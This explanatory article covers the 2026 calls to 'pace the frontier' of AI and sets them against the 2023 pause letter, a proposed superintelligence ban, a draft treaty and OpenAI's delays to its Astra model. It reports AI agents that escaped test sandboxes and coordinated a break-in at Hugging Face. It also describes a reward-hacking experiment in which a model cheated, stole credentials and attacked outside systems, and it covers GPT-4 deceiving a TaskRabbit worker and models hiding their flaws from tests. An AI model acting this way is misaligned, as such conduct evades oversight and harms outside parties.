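# "Pacing the frontier" and the AI pause: what the 2026 slowdown call asked companies to do

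## How AI companies came to call for a slowdown

"Pacing the frontier" is a proposal to slow the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve, without stopping their development, so that safety work can keep up. The phrase spread in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement with that title. On September 12, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on the whole industry, including his own company, to start slowing down in this way. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's close rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed the same day.

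### How companies build and use a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or beyond the highest level of capability reached so far. Work on one begins with pretraining, which is usually the longest stage. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network, which repeatedly predicts the next piece of the data. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the network's internal numbers, called "weights", to make its predictions slightly better. A large run can occupy a data center for months.

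A freshly pretrained model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. It may answer a question with five more questions, because a list of questions is a plausible way to continue the text. Further training, which developers usually call post-training, teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and write working code. Staff show the model examples of good behavior, set it tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Much of a current model's skill as an agent (a program that works through a task over many steps without constant supervision) comes from this stage, as do its habits about what to refuse and when to stop.

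The company's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test the model during and after training. They measure what it can do, including harmful tasks such as breaking into computer systems. They also look for misalignment, meaning goals or behavior that differ from what the developers intended. For riskier tests, they use a sandbox, a computer environment that is supposed to be closed off from the outside world.

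A company's own staff are usually the first to use a new model, which is called internal deployment. The charts in Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* list Claude Mythos Preview twice, once for when staff got access and again for its release. Some models never reach customers. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that OpenAI described one of its more capable systems of that summer as a research prototype that it never meant to release. So a company can hold back a release, and lose sales as a result, while its researchers keep using the model every day, including to build the next one.

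### AI models that help to build AI models

In their June report for Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work of building a frontier model into engineering, which covers writing code, running infrastructure and supervising training runs, and research, which covers choosing experiments and interpreting results. Together these make up AI R&D, the work that produces more capable models, and AI now does some of both.

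By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they could have without it, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high.

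The evidence on research is more mixed. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a less clearly defined test, the company asked Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the bottom and top of the scoring scale. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

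Models are still weak at deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. This selection favored the models, because the human had chosen badly each time. On 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

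This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for different degrees of automation. Favaro and Clark reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and they wrote in June that "we are not there yet". Three months later, Amodei used it for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and said that this was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements don't conflict, because they use the term differently.

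At the least automated stage of AI development, a programmer copies a few lines of code from a chatbot into a text editor, as Anthropic's staff did from 2023. At the next stage, agents write and run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic placed itself at this stage in mid-2026. At the third, models would do nearly all of the work, while people would still set the directions and judge the results. At the last stage, "full" recursive self-improvement, models build their successors without human involvement, and the supply of computing power largely determines the pace.

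People disagree about how quickly a company will move along that range, partly because it is unclear how much research depends on judgment. If the hard part of research is knowing which problem to work on, an AI assistant with mediocre judgment will only speed up the easy part. Favaro and Clark answer that most progress in AI has been incremental: somebody scales something up, sees what breaks, fixes it and tries again. They argue that models are already good at this, so progress compounds even if models never develop good judgment. Bottlenecks could still slow progress. When Claude began to produce code faster than people could review it, review held Anthropic up, and a shortage of chips or electricity could later hold up every company. Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely but do not rule it out.

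They worry about models that build their own successors. Today's models rarely misbehave, but a rare fault in such a model could pass to its successor and grow, while the people in charge understand each generation less than the one before.

### From June to September 2026

Anthropic's report, published on June 4, closed by saying that the company wanted governments and developers to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI so that society and safety research could catch up. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if there were a way to verify that others at or near the frontier had done so. A pause by one company alone would mostly change who was in front. AFP and Reuters, in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* (2026), later shortened this position to a call to slow or suspend development. Scientific American was closer to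 the text when it reported that companies should be "ready to slow down".

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI's offices, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated among themselves over several days. Anthropic and OpenAI announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, and both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

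The employees' statement appeared on July 28, soon after the Hugging Face news. In it, they warned of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and said that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to back them.

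The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and a few days later the programmer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Andrew Trask counted names on the first evening and found 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of staff based on LinkedIn headcounts. These shares are small but include many of the most senior people. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

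Such a broad list of signers required loose wording, and they did not all have the same thing in mind. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but signed because he thought somebody should have a plan for one. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" could refer equally to this summer's break-ins and to human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was necessary.

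Both leading companies endorsed the statement, though OpenAI did so guardedly, saying it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman sounded more urgent when he spoke to reporters at the Capitol on July 29. He said that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

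On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years pretraining models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He had thought Anthropic was the more careful of the two. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI whose abilities exceed human intelligence.) He added that people who build AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The July statement had covered risks that might emerge and tools that governments might need, whereas Coxon accused two named companies of already being reckless. Within days the argument had moved from the trade press into Congress.

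Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), came out that Saturday, September 12. Berkowitz, in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026), judged that it was not necessarily an answer to Coxon. The two reasons Amodei gave predated the resignation. The first was speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Anthropic's own figures from June provide limited evidence of this acceleration. The length of task that models could reliably complete had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months under the earlier trend.

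His second reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He said they had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". The attacks did little harm, but Amodei thought this was only because the agents were not yet capable of more. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation for this, so it is best read as an informed guess by someone who sees unreleased models. He thought every frontier company, not just OpenAI, should act as though the incident had happened to it, and said milder ones had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

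He then went further than the June report, which had treated slowing down as an option to prepare for. He said companies "must slow the pace" under a three-step plan. Anthropic would take the first step, giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, without waiting for anyone else.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," in a post that Reece quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Altman said the subject had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access, but did not say how much OpenAI would slow down, or when. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Berkowitz pointed out that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centers.

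The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a self-serving case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. When reporters asked Donald Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down, he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way.

On September 29 Trump nevertheless signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, who promised internal controls and outside audits, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined possible legislation. He also disclosed in the essay that Anthropic had delayed training, as Lotz reported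 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

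## What pacing asked for, compared with a pause and a moratorium

Pacing, a pause and a moratorium would all delay more capable AI models. A company that paces keeps training models and doing research, but more slowly. A company that pauses stops a defined activity for a while, such as training models above a set level. A moratorium is a ban imposed by a government or treaty, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. To judge whether a company has kept its word, you also need to know what it agreed to limit, by how much, and who decides when it may speed up again.

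### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September plan begins with something that one company can do alone and ends with something that needs rival governments to agree.

Pacing starts with embedded evaluators, outside assessors whom Anthropic promised to admit without waiting for other companies. At every frontier company, they would check safety practices, report incidents and examine both the training process and the resulting models. Anthropic called on governments to require this of the other companies. The evaluators get the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). This was the only one of the three steps that Anthropic committed itself to in September. It does not slow anything down, but is meant to let outsiders verify a slowdown once companies have agreed on one.

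The slowdown itself comes in the next step, coordination within democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei thought some of these agreements would need government support because competition law may forbid them. Altman, however, said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but could work on safety without new legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

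Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and setting a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side its deterrent. The blogger Jeroen Vonk (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that even Amodei called the strongest version unlikely.

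Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. But "adequate" is vague, and the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Amodei began to put numbers on his proposal only in the second essay, at the end of November. For the eleven weeks before that, a company could accept the whole plan without committing to a particular speed.

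The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, called the essay vague and judged that the outside auditors were its most concrete recommendation. The media scholar David Karpf (2026) criticized the auditor proposal in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei had likened the auditors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. On the day the essay came out, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, did call for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones, as Berkowitz reported. But Congress would have to pass that law, so in September nobody could penalize a company for going too fast.

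The economics blog Noahpinion had asked what "pacing" meant even before the essay, when employees of AI companies published their July statement. It found three claims implicit in the statement: that companies were close to fully automating AI R&D, that this would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down was a good response. You can accept the first two and still want something other than pacing, such as a ban.

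OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had suggested when a slowdown might end. In a passage that *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted six days before Amodei's essay, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established". Companies would still have to agree on where to set those bars.

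Amodei revised the three steps in his November essay. In this version, governments work alongside companies on the pace of AI within democracies, and the international step names China and adds that the United States should maintain export controls. He also rejected stopping or pausing AI development more firmly than before, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, he wrote, "we would stop". He did not say in that passage what evidence would change the company's mind.

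### The six-month pause proposed in 2023

The best-known call for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, they said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

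The signers wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers also wanted developers to help policymakers set up AI regulators, track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, establish who is liable when AI causes harm, and fund safety research.

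"Pause Giant AI Experiments" did not call for a stop to AI development in general. A lab could have kept selling GPT-4, studying it, making it more reliable and training weaker models. So Amodei's remark that pacing doesn't mean halting technical progress does not alone distinguish his plan from the letter's. Unlike his plan, the letter would have forbidden the next larger training run for every lab, starting on a known date.

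"Pause Giant AI Experiments" also had gaps. It gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had not published the model's size or the computing power used to train it, so a rival could not have known exactly which systems the pause covered. The letter called for verification but did not say who would do it. It also said that people should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the risks are manageable, but it did not make this a condition for ending the pause, so a lab could have resumed after six months with the protocols unfinished.

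Altman did not sign. At an MIT event that April he said that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", though he agreed that safety work needed to be more rigorous. An early draft of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Altman denied it, called the claim "sort of silly", and told a Senate hearing in May that the company had no plans to start in the next six months. By his account, OpenAI was following a version of the pause for its next flagship model while rejecting the letter that called for it. His own endorsement of pacing in September 2026 lacked the same kind of detail.

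More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading lab announced a pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was training its next flagship model, Gemini. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July, before the six-month pause he had called for would have ended. No government imposed a moratorium either. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the order did not require them to stop the runs, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

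### Two proposals for a ban, and a lawsuit

The Future of Life Institute followed up in October 2025 with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, and people who rarely agree, including Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

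The 2025 statement called for a ban that would last until a condition was met, rather than for a fixed period. Amodei also wants the public to have more time to deliberate, and says that society "must have a say" in how people use AI. The statement would go further and give the public a veto, so development could not proceed without its approval. But the signers gave no way to tell when a company is developing superintelligence. A lab may train a better coding assistant and find that it has also built a better AI researcher. Without a threshold below superintelligence, a regulator might not recognize a breach until the dangerous system exists.

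A month later Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supplied thresholds, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They drafted the articles of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations, usually abbreviated as FLOP:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, members ban the training run altogether.
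- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers may train a model under monitoring.
- Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations, because post-training can add a lot of capability for relatively little computing.

These limits are low. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times what the treaty would allow. The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would set theirs well below that, although people could keep using existing models that are safe.

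Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so the draft concentrates on AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to sit in a monitored facility. Exempting smaller clusters would not leave a large gap, because they are too slow to reach the ban quickly. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, but about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Someone who wanted to break the ban in secret would need far more hardware, which is harder to hide.

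Counting operations works only as long as each operation yields roughly the same amount of capability. If researchers find a training method that is ten times more efficient, a permitted run can produce a model that previously required a prohibited one. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that leads toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. This is the most intrusive part of the draft, since it would restrict what scientists may study and publish as well as what data centers may run. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with force against the offending facilities.

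Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but they conceded that the political will did not exist and warned that new methods could weaken the agreement. A year of rapid progress has probably increased that risk. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) lists the agreement as one possible deal to negotiate with China after pausing AI R&D.

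Some campaigners are seeking a halt through the courts, without Congress or a treaty. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A judge could punish companies that disobeyed an order, while Amodei's plan had no such enforcement in September. However, the order would bind only the companies in the suit, and the judge would have to decide which models count as the most advanced.

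Set side by side, the four main proposals differ most in what would count as breaking them.

| | Pacing: Amodei's September plan | Pause: the 2023 letter | Prohibition: the 2025 statement | Moratorium: the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity restricted | The rate of "unchecked" progress. Training and research continue | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence | Training above 10²⁴ operations, further training above 10²³, and some research |
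| Length | Open. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two | At least six months | Indefinite | Indefinite |
| Trigger | None. Companies should start now | None. Labs should stop at once | The start of a prohibition | The agreement's entry into force |
| Condition for resuming full speed | None set. Companies take "adequate time" on each model and evaluators confirm it | None binding after six months, though labs should have written safety protocols | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Development can go ahead without catastrophic risk |
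| Who enforces | Evaluators check and companies agree on limits, with government support | The labs, or governments if the labs fail to act | Not specified | Member governments, using chip tracking and inspections |
| What a breach would look like | Shutting evaluators out. There is no set speed to exceed | Starting a training run for a model stronger than GPT-4 | Unclear until a system is close to superintelligence | A run above the limit, or a large chip cluster outside monitored facilities |

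Anthropic could have put evaluators in place and kept its September promise in full without slowing down, whereas a lab that trained a stronger model during the 2023 pause would have violated its terms.

### What the extra time is for

Amodei's main objection to the 2023 letter is that labs would have had nothing useful to do with the pause. He writes that the question was always "What would you do with the extra time?" Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what happens when developers don't.

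*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, by the documentation engineer Brittney Ball (2026), summarizes the four kinds of work he says would benefit. The first, which he calls operational excellence, covers monitoring, secure sandboxes, and cleaning up training data and training tasks. The second is alignment, which means training models to behave as intended. The third is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which he compares to a brain scan. The fourth is testing, where developers need a wider range of tests because more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding problems.

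At least one of these jobs is overdue. Amodei attributes Anthropic's recent incidents partly to faulty training tasks that the company failed to filter out, and calls that filtering "reasonably diligent, but not well enough", as Vonk reports. If the software that scores a task has a loophole, a model can earn a reward by cheating, and further training then reinforces the habit. In an experiment that Amodei's essay links to, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real tasks with known loopholes. By the end, 40% of its attempts involved some form of cheating. In simulated tests, the same model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The researchers had set out to produce a model that misbehaved, so these results don't show how often Anthropic's products cheat. They do support Amodei's point about timing, because nobody could have run this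 experiment in 2023, when models had little ability to break out of sandboxes.

His account of 2023 is still too dismissive. In tests before its release, GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment to get help with a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People had set up the exercise and helped it along, and the model failed at the larger goal of surviving and spreading on its own, so limiting the claim to "significant" deception may be fair. But researchers could at least begin to study deception. Interpretability is a stronger counterexample. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* separated the activity of a tiny language model into thousands of features that people could understand. Seven months later, the company applied the method to one of its full-sized models. Biologists similarly learned a great deal about genes from bacteria, even though they learned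 little about psychology.

People would also have had useful work to do during a pause in 2023, because most of what the signers wanted did not depend on having agents to study. Legislators can write liability rules, and auditors can learn their trade, while the models are still weak. Some of the common safety standards, outside auditors and mandatory tests that Amodei is now asking for could have been ready by the summer of 2026. Six months might not have been enough, though, and a pause might not have made anybody do the work.

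The dispute is older than either text. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from AI Impacts, listed arguments that people made against slowing AI, including that safety work is probably better when researchers do it just before the risky systems arrive. Amodei's case for acting in 2026 rather than 2023 is a version of this argument. It is reasonable for technical research, because the systems under study look more like the ones to worry about. But it puts most of the work into a short period, and nobody knows when that period will end. If Amodei has misjudged how much time is left, work that could have started earlier will be late.

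Amodei's "extra year or two" is how much later models would reach critical levels of capability, not how long companies would stop. The closer that point is, the more developers would have to slow down to gain the same amount of time. If it is one year away at full speed, they would have to halve the rate of progress to gain one year, or cut it to a third to gain two. If it is only six months away, they would have to cut the rate to a third to gain one year, or a fifth to gain two. Amodei thought that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet might be 6 to 12 months away, but he may place the critical level later, in which case a gentler slowdown would be enough.

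Halving the rate of progress would return it roughly to its earlier pace. Anthropic's June figures showed the length of task that models can complete doubling about every four months. At half the speed, it would double every eight months, compared with about seven under the earlier trend. This fits Amodei's description of going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". A six-month pause could have delayed progress by six months at most, and by less if labs had used the time to prepare larger training runs and then caught up.

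A slower schedule does not by itself put more people on safety work. A company could reduce its training runs and assign the freed researchers to products, or to finding better algorithms for the next run. Amodei writes that "we must make wise use of the time we gain" and says that Anthropic will redouble its efforts on safety. To check that, an outsider would need to know how many people and how much computing power the company gives to each of his four areas, before and during the slowdown. Interpretability is the most important area to check. Amodei concedes that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what goes on inside the models, and estimates that a focused effort could greatly improve that understanding in one to two years.

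### Whether slowing down is enough

Häggström thinks Amodei has drawn the wrong conclusion from his own warnings. He imagines driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He wrote that Amodei's September proposal amounts to slowing to about 50 km/h, when the only sensible thing is to stop the car. After reading the November figures, he decided 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

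If the edge in this analogy is a year away at 90 km/h, slowing to 50 km/h adds almost ten months, and slowing to 85 km/h adds about three weeks. But Häggström's objection does not depend on the exact speed, because the extra time is worth little if the driver still cannot see the edge when the car gets there.

His metaphor leaves out that drivers in fog slow down until they can stop within the distance they can see. For an AI company, the distance it can see is how early its tests would reveal a dangerous capability or a hidden fault. The stopping distance is how much more capable its models become before it notices and acts. Slower progress shortens the stopping distance, and better tests and interpretability let the company see further. So pacing can work if warnings come early enough and the company actually slows or stops when they do.

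The evidence so far on whether danger will be visible in advance favors Häggström. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face over several days, and Amodei himself says that more capable models may be better at hiding their problems. Someone who believes the tests might miss the point at which models become dangerous has good reason to want a stop. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it.

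Lifland, who works at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead doubts the timetable. He does not believe researchers are "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the safety work. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. If he is right, the extra year or two would help but fall far short of the time needed.

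Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei merely asserts that good operations plus "a moderate amount of caution" will also be enough for superintelligence. This is probably the hardest disagreement to settle, because a clean record with current models would show that a company runs its operations well, but not that the same methods work on a system that understands its overseers better than they understand it.

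Olson wants companies to stop one line of work and keep the rest of the business going. She argues that if Amodei really agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning, he would halt research on agents that can create their own successors. She thinks Anthropic could still be extremely valuable by helping customers make better use of the models it already has. As a precedent, she cites the biologists who called in 1974 for a voluntary moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments.

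That episode is an example of a workable pause. The biologists named certain types of experiment and asked colleagues everywhere to hold off until they had assessed the hazards. The following February, they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The halt worked partly because it covered a narrow activity and the scientists knew what they had to settle before resuming. They also had much less money at stake than AI companies do, and nobody was using gene splicing to improve the technique itself. An AI company would find it harder to define which research to pause, since a model that writes ordinary code can also write code for training the next model.

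Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, also recommends pacing to people who want faster progress, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". He is adapting a military saying, which means that people who rush make mistakes and then lose more time repairing them than they saved. OpenAI and Anthropic provided a small example in the summer of 2026, when both had to pause some evaluations after their models escaped. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested a similar standard in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. He said we should judge AI the way we judge airlines, by whether they run on time and haven't had a crash.

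This gives a company a selfish reason to pace, which may outlast a burst of public concern. That reason applies to accidents that a company can survive and learn from, as airlines have. But Häggström worries about an accident that nobody survives, and he thinks a smoother route that reaches superintelligence sooner would make matters worse.

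## Delaying releases and slowing training runs

A company can slow down by delaying the release of a finished model or the start of its next training run. OpenAI did some of both with its Astra model in summer 2026, and Anthropic delayed a training run that November.

### What OpenAI held back

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. It had rated earlier models no higher than "High". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter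 security rules. It also told the White House that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had already slowed training by then. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it halted reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error part of post-training, on its newest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then resumed smaller runs under tighter controls but kept its largest planned RL run on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and shifting resources to safety. The pause was partial, since smaller runs and tests continued.

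Automated monitors now watch OpenAI's more capable models whenever they use tools in RL training or tests. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring, which will continue after the pause, adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

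OpenAI restarted the big run on August 28. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra was Critical, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. On September 3 it released Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised access to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first announcement. It is hard to say how late Astra was, because OpenAI's August announcements did not give the original planned release date. The RL runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), so OpenAI could release Astra itself six days after restarting the big run.

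OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. Another test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The delay can't account for all of the improvement, because some of the alignment work began during pretraining. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor, and called the decline serious.

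### What a late release leaves running

Until a company releases a model, criminals cannot sign up for it and use it to attack hospitals or banks. The company can use the delay to train the model to refuse such requests, build software that catches any it doesn't refuse, and fix flaws the model has found. The company can also release the model in stages. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to other defenders later.

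OpenAI distinguishes this danger of misuse from the danger that the model itself takes unauthorized actions, which also exists inside the company. For example, delaying release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

Delaying a release also doesn't stop AI R&D, since staff can keep using the model to build its successor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI R&D probably accounted for most of the acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.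 But if they are roughly right, a model can greatly speed up progress before any customer has used it.

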